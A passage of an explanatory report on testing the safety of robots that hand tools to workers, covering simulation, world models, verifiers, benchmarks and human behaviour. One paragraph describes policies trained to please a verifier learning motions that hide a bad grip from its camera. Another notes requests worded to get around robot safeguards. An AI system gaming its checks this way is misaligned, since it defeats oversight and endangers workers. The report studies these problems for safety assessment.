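$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the robot is slower than a critical speed} \\ e^{-d} & \text{if it is faster and at distance } d \text{ from the worker} \\ 1 + F/F_{\max} & \text{if it is faster and touches her with force } F \end{cases}$$

The algorithm first simulated the sequences closest to the normal routine. It then took the riskiest ones and varied the worker's walking speed and where she put the part, looking for more dangerous versions. The researchers had deliberately built flaws into the workplace. With 500 simulations, the search found 34 hazardous sequences on average, compared with 26.7 for random testing. With only 300, it did no better than random testing, finding 16.9 compared with 17.2.

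The formula also gives a slow robot a risk of zero, so a search based on it would never report an open blade moving slowly into a palm. Huck and colleagues add that their method can find violations but cannot guarantee that there are none, and that their simple simulated worker never strays from her walking path.

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), rewarded a virtual human for provoking unsafe situations and tested this approach on six industrial workplaces. *ROBOGATE* (2026) varies the objects instead of the person. It changes eight conditions, including friction, mass and the number of obstacles, and focuses on the boundary between success and failure.

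### Importance sampling: from finding failures to counting them

A search that finds 34 hazards does not tell an assessor how often they would occur. Importance sampling does, by making rare conditions common in the simulation and then correcting for it. Each simulated run $i$ gets a weight $W_i$, which is the probability of its conditions in reality divided by their probability in the simulation. The estimated failure rate is

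$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i\, f_i$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a worker lets go early in one handover out of 1,000, and the cutter then falls one time in ten. Ordinary simulation would produce about one fall in 10,000 runs. If the engineer makes the simulated worker let go early in half of all runs, 1,000 runs produce about 50 falls. Each fall has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. This estimate is fairly precise, and it takes a tenth of the runs that ordinary simulation would typically need to produce a single fall.

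Reducing the number of runs needed is valuable even when failures are not especially rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a robot called Go2. At that rate, ordinary sampling would take about 280,000 runs to observe 100 failures, and fifty physical trials would most likely show none.

The estimate is accurate only if the weights are. If workers let go early in one handover out of 100, the true rate of falls is ten times higher than estimated, and running more simulations would not reveal the error. The estimate can also miss failures outside the emphasised conditions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) therefore mixes in samples from the ordinary distribution, which keeps the weights bounded and allows a high-confidence bound on the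 failure probability.

### Dummies with sensors

Engineers can also learn more from physical tests by replacing the person with a dummy. A dummy hand with force and pressure sensors under a replaceable skin could receive thousands of handovers, including some with the blade deliberately left open. The sensors would record where the gripper presses and how hard, and engineers could check the skin for marks from the blade. A simple force measurement at a few chosen points would miss these details.

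But an engineer has to decide how the dummy moves, and still needs observations of people to do so. A dummy that always holds its palm still, for example, cannot show what happens when a worker startles.

### One handover checked in three ways

Because model checking, simulation and trials have different weaknesses, Webster and colleagues used all three on the same BERT 2 handover and compared the results. They call this corroborative verification and validation. Their main requirement was that the handover succeed at least 95% of the time in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory.

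The first step was the PRISM model, which assumed that the person did everything right and that each sensor reading was correct 95% of the time. It predicted a success rate of almost exactly 100%. The simulator, which ran the robot's real control code, gave only 80 successes in 100 runs. In the other 20, the object slipped out of the robot's hand, a failure that the PRISM model did not include.

Next they had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times. It dropped the object three times, far less often than in simulation. Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot lost its grip in two, failed to detect the volunteer's pull in seven, and misjudged the position of the volunteer's hand in three.

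The researchers used these failures to correct the simulator. They replaced default values for mass, materials and joint limits, added errors to the simulated motion tracking, and lowered the weakest pull of the simulated person from 5 newtons to 1. The new version succeeded in 439 of 500 runs (87.8%). It also crashed once because the software that plans the arm's motion did not respond in time. This fault had not appeared in the trials, and the control code could not handle it.

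Correcting the formal model took more thought. When the researchers entered the measured sensor errors, the success rate stayed near 100%. The model allowed the robot to read its sensors again and again until all three were right, whereas the measured errors applied to a whole handover. They changed the model so that each sensor gave one verdict per handover, then added the grip failures and the crash:

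$$\left(1-\tfrac{7}{98}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{3}{98}\right)(1-0.02)(1-0.002) \approx 0.880$$

All three methods now agreed on about 88%, so the robot met the laboratory requirement but not the factory one.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tuned the simulator and the model to the same 100 trials, so the three figures are not independent. Those trials alone are compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 94%. Eight of the ten volunteers also had robotics experience, and everyone practised until they succeeded three times in a row. A stronger test would be to predict the result for new volunteers before running the trials.

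The disagreements taught the researchers more. They exposed the missing grip failures, the unrealistic friction and the misunderstood sensor errors, each of which could have gone unnoticed if they had used one method alone. The other requirements, which the researchers did not bring into agreement, show further gaps:

| Requirement | Formal model | 500 simulations | 100 user trials |
|---|---|---|---|
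| Do not let go if the person is not ready | Always met | Met in all 53 relevant runs | Not tested, because everyone was ready |
| Start at restricted speed | Not in the model | Violated in 63 | Violated in 20 of 98 |
| Stay below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | Not in the model | Not tested, because they never came that close | Met in all 90 relevant trials |

### What simulation leaves out at close range

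The last row of the table shows that the simulated person and robot never came within 10 centimetres of each other in 500 runs, although real people came that close to the robot in most trials. A simulation can therefore produce thousands of successful handovers without ever testing the close interaction that matters most.

Contact is hard to simulate. Whether a cutter stays in the gripper depends on friction, the shape of the fingers and the exact points where they touch it. The first BERT 2 simulator overstated grip failures by a factor of about seven, largely because of placeholder values. If it had understated them, the robot would have looked safer than it was.

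Simulations can also be wrong about soft tissue. In the speed formula for contact, peak force grows with the square root of the tissue's stiffness. If an engineer simulates a clamped hand with half its true stiffness and predicts a force of 140 newtons, the actual force would be about 198 newtons. Even with the correct stiffness, the formula's spring model of tissue does not cover cuts.

People also react to what the robot does. A simulated worker follows a script or a statistical model and pulls a hand away only if someone has included that reaction. A real worker may lean in to see better, change hands or grab a falling cutter. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a report by the Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind, lists people and soft objects among the things that are especially hard to reproduce in conventional simulators.

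Engineers can measure part of the resulting error. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, describes SureSim, a method that pairs a few real trials with simulations of the same situations. It uses the average difference between the paired results to correct the result of a much larger set of simulations. Suppose 10,000 simulated handovers succeed 95% of the time. In 100 paired cases, the simulated robot succeeds 93 times and the real one 88 times, a difference of 5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is then 95 − 5 = 90%.

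The correction applies only to the policy and conditions used in the paired trials, so engineers would have to repeat it after retraining. It also cannot correct for accidents that never occurred in those trials. A hundred real handovers may show that the simulator overstates the success rate by five percentage points, but they provide almost no information about an injury that happens once in 100,000 handovers.

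### Testing a policy inside a learned world model

Developers have begun to replace the hand-built simulator with a world model, a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's action. The policy acts on the predicted images as if they came from real cameras. Developers don't have to model each tool or bench by hand, and they can use an image editor to add a knife or a person to the scene.

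The Gemini Robotics team tested a world model against more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight policies and five tasks. The model ranked the policies well, although it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would hurt performance more than a new background. The team then used it to generate scenes with hazards and ambiguous requests, found potentially unsafe behaviour, and reproduced examples of it on real robots. This use is promising because a failure confirmed by a physical test is worth knowing about, even if the model is wrong about how often it happens.

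Several newer models also agree closely with real results. Developers usually report this agreement as a correlation, and *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses one to define a good evaluator. A correlation of 1 means that the predicted and real success rates, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line.

- *ProWorld* (2026) reached 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, while two other world models reached 0.33 and 0.67.
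- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies. Its world model replayed each policy's recorded actions, so the policies did not have to respond to the generated images.
- *Physical Canvas* (2026), whose model covers touch as well as vision, improved from 0.602 to 0.885 after its developers added information about the state of the scene to its training.

A high correlation does not mean that the predicted rates are right, because a model that overestimated every policy's success rate by 30 percentage points would still have a correlation of 1. The line fitted to *ProWorld*'s results implies that a policy with a real success rate of zero would appear to succeed in about 10% of generated runs.

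World models trained on few failures tend to predict success where the robot would fail. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a robot that failed to lift a milk carton, while the generated video showed a clean lift. It attributes the error to training data in which most attempts succeed. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that baseline models turned failed grasps into successes. Its own model reduced the average error, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

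The most detailed evidence comes from *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether world models reproduce how, where and when policies fail. The study compared seven world models with a conventional simulator on 20 two-armed tasks. Across five policies, the correlation between success rates in the models and in the simulator ranged from −0.31 to 0.60. Two runs of the simulator had a correlation of 0.94, so chance explains little of the gap.

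These correlations are much lower than *ProWorld*'s, perhaps partly because the comparisons were made differently. *ProWorld*'s 12 pairs mix different tasks, so a model can score well by predicting which tasks are hard. Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared policies within each task, which is closer to what an assessor needs when choosing between two versions of a handover policy.

The models were also poor at showing where a policy stops being reliable. In one task, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, 95% of the predictions understated the size of the change. An assessor who relied on these models could wrongly conclude that the robot can handle a cutter lying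 at any angle.

Most of these studies measure whether a robot completes a task with objects, not whether it hurts anyone. A generated video of a handover would show a plausible hand but not how hard the gripper squeezes it, and the hand's reaction would be only a prediction by the network. World models are therefore better for suggesting physical tests of close interaction than for replacing them.

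### Who decides whether a run was safe?

Every count of failures depends on someone or something that recognises them. Wan and colleagues call this a verifier, and their survey, published in September 2026, covers about 150. They group verifiers by the source of the judgement:

| Source of the judgement | Example for the handover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A reviewer watches the video | Costly, and reviewers can disagree |
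| A written rule | "The gripper opens only if a hand is on the handle" | Needs accurate measurements and the right rule |
| A separate neural network | A vision-language model scores the video | Can be wrong on unfamiliar scenes |
| The robot's own model | The policy reports that it is confident | Can be confident about a mistake |

Verdicts further down the table are generally easier to obtain and more frequent, but less credible as evidence about the task. The title's "no free checker" refers to this tradeoff. Written rules fit the pattern less neatly because they are easy to apply and can carry formal guarantees, though these hold only where the rule and the measurements match reality.

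The BERT 2 study required the robot to hand over the object if the person was ready, but it judged readiness differently in simulation and in user trials. The simulated check relied on the robot's sensors to determine whether the person was ready, and it found no violations in 446 runs. In the user trials, people judged readiness from what they saw and found ten violations in 98 runs, caused by the same sensors that the simulated check had relied on.

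Neural networks used as judges make mistakes that are more basic. Wan and colleagues cite a test in which a leading multimodal model called a failed attempt to open a drawer a success. They also describe a verifier that was eight percentage points less accurate on generated videos than on recordings of the same tasks. An assessor who uses a neural network to judge runs inside a world model therefore risks errors from both, and both may overstate the robot's performance if the video shows a success that never happened.

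The problem grows when developers train a policy to please the verifier. If a camera cannot see the underside of the gripper, training may favour motions that hide a bad grip there. Wan and colleagues note that researchers have studied this mainly in language models and have yet to measure it properly for robots. They propose nine figures that developers should report:

| Figure | What developers would report |
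|---|---|
| Independent runs | The number of runs behind each success rate |
| Error rate by type | Bad runs accepted and good runs rejected, counted separately |
| Type of run | Whether a person, a script or the tested policy produced the runs |
| Agreement with people | How often the verifier matches human labels, and how often two people match each other |
| Calibration | Whether runs with a score of 0.9 succeed 90% of the time |
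| Transfer to other robots | The extra error on a robot absent from the verifier's training |
| Transferable gain | How much of a policy's improvement other verifiers confirm |
| Error over training | The verifier's error on the first and last versions of the policy |
| Errors under search | Bad runs that a deliberate search can get the verifier to accept |

The transferable gain is the rise in a policy's score with verifiers not used in training, divided by its rise with the verifier used in training. If those rises are 5 and 20 points, the ratio is 0.25, and three quarters of the apparent progress is doubtful.

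For safety, the most important of these figures is the share of dangerous runs that the verifier accepts, because it changes the zero-failure bound. If a verifier notices only a fraction $q$ of dangerous events, a clean record of $T$ hours shows only that

$$\lambda < \frac{3}{qT}$$

A verifier that detects half of the dangerous events doubles the required time from 3 million hours to 6 million. To estimate $q$, people must examine both the runs the verifier passed and those it flagged. They also need enough known dangerous events, staged with dummies if necessary, to measure how many it misses.

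## How do learned robot policies and monitors score on safety tests that involve people?

A benchmark lets developers compare robot policies by giving each one the same tasks and scoring the results by the same rule. LIBERO, a widely used benchmark for VLAs, consists of simulated tabletop tasks. A run counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal in time, even if it knocks over a glass on the way. Several research groups have therefore built benchmarks that also record collisions, excessive force or the response to unsafe instructions. Two of the most detailed, both from 2026, place simulated people near the robot.

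### Robot arms near simulated hands

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) contains 75 simulated tasks in five suites, two of which involve people. In the human-robot interaction suite, the robot works with a simulated person. For example, one instruction in the benchmark is to pick up a bowl and bring it to the speaker. In the hand-object avoidance suite, the robot must avoid a simulated hand holding an object. The other three suites cover safe grasping, obstacles on a table, and unsafe instructions.

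The researchers also generated 19,664 collision-free demonstrations to train the VLAs. An operator marked a few key poses, such as the grasp and the placement, and a motion planner calculated a path around the obstacles. The demonstrations cover only the two easier levels of each physical suite. The hardest level uses wording, hands or objects that the demonstrations don't include.

A run ends in failure if the robot touches something it must avoid, or if its gripper presses too hard on a protected object. The success rates below count only runs in which the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule. Each rate comes from 150 runs.

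| VLA | With a person: standard | Person or objects shifted | Reworded instruction | Avoiding a hand: still | Moving hand | Unfamiliar hand and object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85% | 89% | 83% | 55% | 59% | 51% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 75% | 85% | 73% | 51% | 55% | 50% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 69% | 81% | 68% | 51% | 52% | 49% |
| VLA-JEPA | 81% | 83% | 59% | 45% | 53% | 47% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68% | 80% | 69% | 61% | 51% | 43% |
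| UniVLA | 47% | 44% | 22% | 18% | 30% | 19% |
| π0 | 26% | 30% | 21% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| OpenVLA | 4% | 22% | 1% | 0% | 21% | 0% |

No VLA succeeded in more than 61% of runs with a hand in the way. Seven of the eight did slightly or much better with a moving hand than with a still one, but this does not show that they can cope with people who move. The simulated hand follows a straight line or a circle at a preset speed, whatever the robot does, and it may leave the path clear part of the time. The still-hand and moving-hand levels also use different tasks.

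A run in this table can fail without a collision. With unfamiliar hands and objects, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs, collided in 10.0%, and neither finished nor collided in the other 38.7%. OpenVLA-OFT collided in 11.7%. A conventional planner that knew the exact position of everything succeeded in 87.0% of runs and never collided, so most of the tasks were feasible.

Cui and colleagues found that in many collision-free failures, the robot stopped too cautiously, hesitated until time ran out, or grasped the wrong object. They do not count these as safety violations. The distinction would be less clear beside a real worker, because a robot that hesitates while holding a box cutter may tempt the worker to reach in and take it.

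The special training appears to matter a great deal. In a separate comparison, without any training on the benchmark's tasks, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of runs. After training on demonstrations without obstacles, it collided in 60.3%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 10.0% above, because the scenes may differ from those with unfamiliar hands. But they suggest that a VLA does not learn to avoid people and objects just by learning to complete tasks.

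### Tasks completed unsafely

LIBERO-Safety uses new tasks and a stricter definition of success, so its results cannot show how much danger the older scores left out. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept the original tasks of LIBERO and of RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. It recorded the runs of 24 policies and checked them afterwards against eight kinds of safety rule, including limits on contact forces, the tilt of a carried object and the movement of nearby objects. A rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle that it has to slide into a wine rack.

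The scenes contain no people, but the results show how little a completed task reveals about the way the robot completed it. Combining the published rates gives four possible outcomes:

| Policy and tasks | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, tabletop | 80.6% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, kitchen | 23.1% | 20.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% |
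| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, kitchen | 44.2% | 37.7% | 5.9% | 12.2% |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 81.9% of runs, nearly twice the rate of GigaWorld-Policy-0.1. But it broke a safety rule in 46% of those successful runs, and the two policies had similar shares of runs without any violation, at 50.1% and 52.0%. All nine policies tested on kitchen tasks broke a safety rule in 38–56% of their successful runs. On the tabletop tasks, the 15 policies with success rates above 90% broke a rule in 18–28% of their runs.

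A count of violations treats a slight excess like a severe one, so Fan and colleagues also calculate a severity score. For a contact force of $F$ newtons, it is

$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\,F-200)}{200}\right)$$

A force of 201 newtons has a severity score of 0.005, a force of 300 newtons scores 0.5, and a force of 400 newtons or more scores 1. Average severity is the mean of the worst violation score from each run. Among the kitchen policies, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, largely because it seldom succeeded, but it had the highest average severity.

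The 200-newton limit is loosely based on ISO/TS 15066, and Fan and colleagues describe it as a stand-in for use in simulation, not a certification limit. It would often be too high for a person. A run with a force of 190 newtons could pass, even though the limit is 140 newtons for a clamped hand and 65 newtons for the face.

The results also depend heavily on the force limit. The average share of kitchen runs without a violation falls from 49.1% to 26.3% with a limit of 100 newtons and rises to 76.8% with a limit of 500 newtons. The ranking of the policies generally changes less, although halving the limit changed the rank of many policies. The benchmark is therefore better suited to comparing policies than to deciding whether one is safe enough.

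Simulated forces are imprecise too, because the simulator calculates contact only once per time step and can smooth out a brief peak. A small trial on a real SO-101 arm suggests that unsafe successes also occur on real robots. People who labelled videos of the trial judged 4 of the 26 successful runs unsafe.

### Can a vision-language model warn of a collision?

Even a formally verified runtime monitor needs correct information about where people are. A vision-language model might provide this information in scenes that nobody has written a rule for.

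*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests vision-language models on TouchSafeBench, a benchmark of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a Spot robot with an arm shares a room with a person. In half of the episodes, the robot follows the person. In the rest, both move objects.

The models saw short clips made up of three moments from an episode and had to do two tasks:

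- **Recognising contact:** Is the robot safe, touching the scene (a wall or furniture, for instance), or touching the person?
- **Warning of contact:** Is the robot about to hit the scene, about to hit the person, or neither?

Each task had 450 clips, divided equally among the three possible answers. The simulator supplied the correct answers, so nobody had to judge from the images whether two bodies had touched.

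Wang and colleagues score the answers by macro-F1, which takes account of both missed events and false alarms. Suppose 150 clips show contact with a person. A model reports such contact in 100 clips and is right in 60 of them. Its precision $P$ is 60/100, or 60%, and its recall $R$ is 60/150, or 40%. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.6+0.4} = 48\%$$

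Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. A model that always answered "safe" would be right on a third of the clips but have a macro-F1 of only 17%. Random guessing would give about 33%.

The table shows the results when the models had images from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, and from two external cameras. Near misses are clips in which the robot and the person are less than 1.5 metres apart but do not collide.

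| | Recognising contact (macro-F1) | Warning of contact (macro-F1) | Near misses that caused a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 47.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2% | 48.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3% | 40.8% | 34.0% |
| Human expert | 74.1% | 75.3% | 22.2% |

GPT-5.5's 56.2% was the best result of any model on either task. The highest score for warnings was 51.2%, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached with colour-coded depth images from the arm and head cameras. Rewording the questions improved GPT-5.5's accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, which could be chance.

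The human score comes from one expert, so it is only a rough reference. The expert did much worse without the external cameras, scoring a macro-F1 of 58.3% for recognising contact and raising false alarms on 46.9% of near misses. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from what the cameras can see.

False alarms are a serious problem in handovers because the robot has to come close to the worker every time. A monitor that raised the alarm in about 70% of close encounters would interrupt most deliveries, and workers would soon want to turn it off. But a monitor with few false alarms can still detect collisions poorly. When Gemini Robotics-ER was given only a map of the room with the paths of the robot and the person, its false-alarm rate fell to 6%, but its F1 score for imminent collisions with the scene was 8.5%.

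Even a correct warning could come too late. The clips of imminent collisions with a person end 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact. The robot in the earlier separation example needed half a second to react and stop, in addition to the time the model would take to answer.

### Why contact with the scene was hardest to see

On average, the models recognised contact with a person in 39% of cases and contact with the scene in only 21.5%. They would have done better by guessing. When they had to warn of a collision with the scene, they were right in 34.1% of cases.

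In one example, a wall filled the view of the camera on the robot's arm. The model answered that there was no contact because the robot's body was behind the camera. In other clips, models judged contact by whether surfaces overlapped or deformed, which the cameras could not show. The person's presence also caused errors. In about half of their wrong answers about imminent collisions with the scene, models predicted that the robot would hit the person instead.

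The human expert also found these contacts difficult, because no camera showed the robot's whole body and a light touch left no visible trace. But the weakness still matters for people's safety, because a monitor that misjudges the gap between the arm and the bench may fail to stop the gripper from clamping a worker's hand there.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether unrealistic graphics could explain the poor results. They gave GPT-5.5 images from THÖR-MAGNI, a set of recordings of a real mobile robot driving among walking people. The robot never touched anyone, so the model only had to classify whether the robot was within 1 metre of the person wearing the camera. GPT-5.5 was right in 52% of 50 clips, about the same as guessing, and raised a false alarm in 10 of 12 near misses.

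The model followed the distance rule almost perfectly, but it estimated distance poorly. In 6 of the 20 images in which the robot was more than 2 metres away, the model put the distance at less than 1 metre. It scored higher, at 66%, when predicting an approach from images half a second apart, perhaps because the movement was easier to see. This check is small and uses a camera on the person's head instead of on the robot, but it makes unrealistic graphics an unlikely explanation for the errors. Engineers have little reason to use a vision-language model to measure distance when a laser scanner can do it.

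These scores are for models available in May 2026. The robotics model now has a successor, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and in a test of human proximity. The model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) also lists gains in monitoring human safety. These gains come from other tests, so they do not show how the new model would score on TouchSafeBench.

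The newsletter article *gemini robotics er 2 explained* describes a demonstration in which the new model stops a humanoid when someone comes near and lets it continue once the area is clear. This is useful for a robot that works alone, but it would prevent a handover.

*EgoSafetyBench* (2026) uses 1,200 scenarios filmed from the robot's point of view to test whether vision-language models can serve as safety guards. In these tests, the models missed specific hazards, and misleading visual cues could fool them.

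### Recognising dangerous situations and requests

A robot can cause harm without a collision, for example by handing an open cutter to a child. Researchers call this a semantic hazard because the danger depends on what the objects are and who is present, as well as on distances and forces.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests whether models understand physical hazards. It includes written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, images combined with safety instructions for a particular robot, and generated videos. The instructions draw on sources such as ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reproduces one of the benchmark's questions, which is how severe the most likely injury would be if the robot carried out an action.

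*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, summarises three weaknesses that the benchmark exposed:

- Models understood danger better from text than from video.
- No model reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body, such as its permitted force or reach.
- Small models that can run on the robot scored lower than large ones that run in a data centre.

The last of these is awkward for close interaction, because a robot that must react to a hand within a fraction of a second cannot wait for a distant server. ASIMOV-Agentic, a newer test from July 2026, checks whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for clarification when needed.

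One suite in LIBERO-Safety measures how often models refuse unsafe instructions. Cui and colleagues tested two embodied foundation models, which interpret images and instructions for a robot. Each model had to decide from a still image whether an instruction was safe to carry out.

| Type of instruction | RoboBrain2.0 refused | RynnBrain-CoP refused |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 80% | 56% |
| Harmless wording, but physically dangerous | 40% | 72% |
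| Dangerous only because of something in the scene | 20% | 36% |

Both models did badly on the last type, which is the most relevant to the box cutter. "Give her the cutter" is a normal request if the blade is retracted and a dangerous one if it is open, so a robot cannot judge the request by its wording alone. People may also deliberately word requests to get around a robot's safeguards, so developers need to test against attacks as well as honest mistakes.

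A model that refused everything would score 100%, so a high refusal rate does not prove good judgement. The researchers also prepared a version of the test with harmless instructions mixed in for this reason. After a model recognises a danger, the arm still has to act on that judgement in time, but neither model in the table was moving a robot when it made its decision.

### What nobody measures at close range

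The benchmarks cover different parts of the problem:

| | LIBERO-Safety | TouchSafeBench | SafeVLA-Bench | ASIMOV-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or simulated person | Simulated | Simulated, plus a small check on recordings of real people | None | Described in text or shown in generated video |
| Moving people | Hands on preset paths in some tasks | Yes | No | In video |
| Contact force | Checked against a limit for the gripper | No, only whether contact occurs | Yes, on objects and furniture | Not measured |
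| Injury | No | No | No | The model predicts its severity |
| Unsafe instructions | Yes, without robot motion | No | No | The model judges the consequences of actions |

None of the benchmarks in the table combines a moving person with measured forces on different parts of the body and an estimate of injury. SafeVLA-Bench measures force most thoroughly but has no people. TouchSafeBench includes full-body, moving people, but it counts a brush against a sleeve as the same kind of event as a blow to the face. ASIMOV-2.0 requires a model to predict injury, but no robot makes contact with anyone.

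Handovers are also hard to test because some contact is intended. A worker taking a cutter from the robot may touch its gripper. TouchSafeBench labels all contact between robot and person as a collision, so a monitor could score perfectly and still stop the robot whenever the worker's fingers touched the gripper. To test handovers properly, a benchmark would have to distinguish a hand on the cutter's handle from a hand caught between the gripper's fingers.

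The tests also measure little of what happens after contact. A LIBERO-Safety run ends at the first violation, and a TouchSafeBench episode ends when the robot touches the person, so neither shows whether the robot would pull back or keep pushing. That difference could mean a bruise or a crushed finger for the worker. The scores don't cover later versions of a policy either.

Several mishaps on the box-cutter robot's list have no close counterpart in any of the four. For example, none measures the cut from a sliding blade or includes a worker who startles and jerks her hand forward. Existing tests come closer to covering other hazards. The simulation framework *OopsieVerse* (2026) converts contact forces, heat and liquids into damage scores for household tasks, so it could register a spilled cup of coffee. However, its scores are for damage to objects and don't measure how badly the coffee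 would burn someone.

### Do better scores mean fewer injuries?

Supporters of benchmarks can point to improvements in safety. Fan and colleagues collected pairs of successful runs by π0.5, one safe and one unsafe, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. On one set of tabletop tasks, the average share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell only from 99.5% to 98.7%. The usual success score could not have guided this training, because both runs in each pair had completed the task.

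Cui and colleagues also reduced OpenVLA-OFT's collision rate with unfamiliar hands from 20.0% to 11.7% by increasing the number of safe demonstrations per task from 50 to 500. *VLSA* (2025) reports that a safety filter that works with existing VLAs improved obstacle avoidance by 59% on a benchmark of 1,600 simulated runs. Without a common test, developers would struggle to tell whether such changes worked.

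Sceptics reply that a policy can improve on a test without becoming safer elsewhere. Safety scores could mislead in the same way as the high success rates that *LIBERO-Plus* questioned. Fan and colleagues used the same safety rules to choose training examples and score the result, so the gain may not carry over to hazards the rules omit. *ARC* adds that a test of a model's behaviour does not establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

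A simple calculation shows how far a collision score is from a risk of injury. If a worker has $n$ handovers per shift, then

$$\text{expected injuries per shift} = n \times p_{\text{contact}} \times p_{\text{injury}}$$

where $p_{\text{contact}}$ is the probability of an unwanted contact in a handover and $p_{\text{injury}}$ is the probability that such a contact injures her. Suppose the 10.0% collision rate of π0.5 applied to the box-cutter robot. With 40 handovers, the worker could expect four unwanted contacts per shift. If a padded arm brushed her sleeve each time, she would probably have no injuries. If an open blade hit her palm, she might have four. The benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

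Even the 10.0% might not apply, because real workers react to the robot, unlike the simulated hands. An assessor would need separate evidence for each of the three numbers in the formula.

The sceptics are therefore right about injury risk, but the benchmarks are still useful. A policy that hits a simulated hand in one run out of ten has a defect that its developer should fix before anyone stands next to the robot. A good score is weaker evidence, because the test may have left out the situation in which the policy would fail. Developers can use these benchmarks to reject policies and to choose between them, but not to show that a policy is safe enough to hand a worker a blade.

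## How can an assessment account for the way people behave and feel?

The worker is the least well modelled part of the system. An engineer can weigh the robot's arm, measure its stopping distance and read the code of its safety functions, but cannot assess a person this way. The worker's movements depend on what she expects the robot to do, whether she is in a hurry, and how many earlier handovers have gone well. They also change as she gets to know the robot, so measuring them once is not enough. An assessor who misjudges how she will behave may approve a robot that injures someone even when it works as designed.

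### The chess robot that broke a child's finger

On 19 July 2022, a robot arm at a Moscow chess tournament grabbed and broke its seven-year-old opponent's finger. The Irish Times' *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (2022) reports that the robot had taken one of the boy's pieces and that he made his next move before it had finished its own. A video shows the gripper pinching his finger for several seconds before adults freed him.

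Sergey Smagin, a Russian chess official, said the boy had apparently broken the safety rules, and called the robot "absolutely safe". Another official said the children had been told to wait, according to Information Age's *Chess robot broke finger of child opponent*. The grandmaster Sergey Karjakin suspected a software error instead.

It is easy to predict that a child short of time will rush a move, so the risk assessment should have covered this as foreseeable misuse, whatever caused the accident. Telling children to wait only gives them information, which is the last resort in the order of protective measures. A gripper too weak to break a finger would have protected the boy whether he broke a rule or the software failed.

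Smagin also said that this was the robot's first incident in 15 years of playing against people, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy’s Finger* (2022). That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even if the robot had played 10,000 games without an injury, the true rate could still have been one injury in about 3,300 games. Games against patient adults are also little evidence of how safe the robot is with a hurried child.

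### Habit, distraction and startle

People who work close to a robot soon start to reach in before it has finished moving. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) found that, after about 30 minutes, newcomers paused less and moved more often at the same time as the robot. An assessor who records only the first few handovers will therefore see workers who are more cautious than usual. The robot in this study never failed or suddenly changed its motion, so the results do not show how people react to a surprise once they have relaxed.

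Distraction is harder to observe because participants usually pay attention. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes the typical person in human-robot studies as relaxed and attentive to the robot. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an attentive worker touches the blade in one handover out of 100,000, and a distracted worker in one out of 1,000. If workers are distracted 5% of the time, the overall rate is

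$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{6}{100{,}000}$$

A trial in which everyone paid attention would understate the risk by a factor of six, however many handovers it included.

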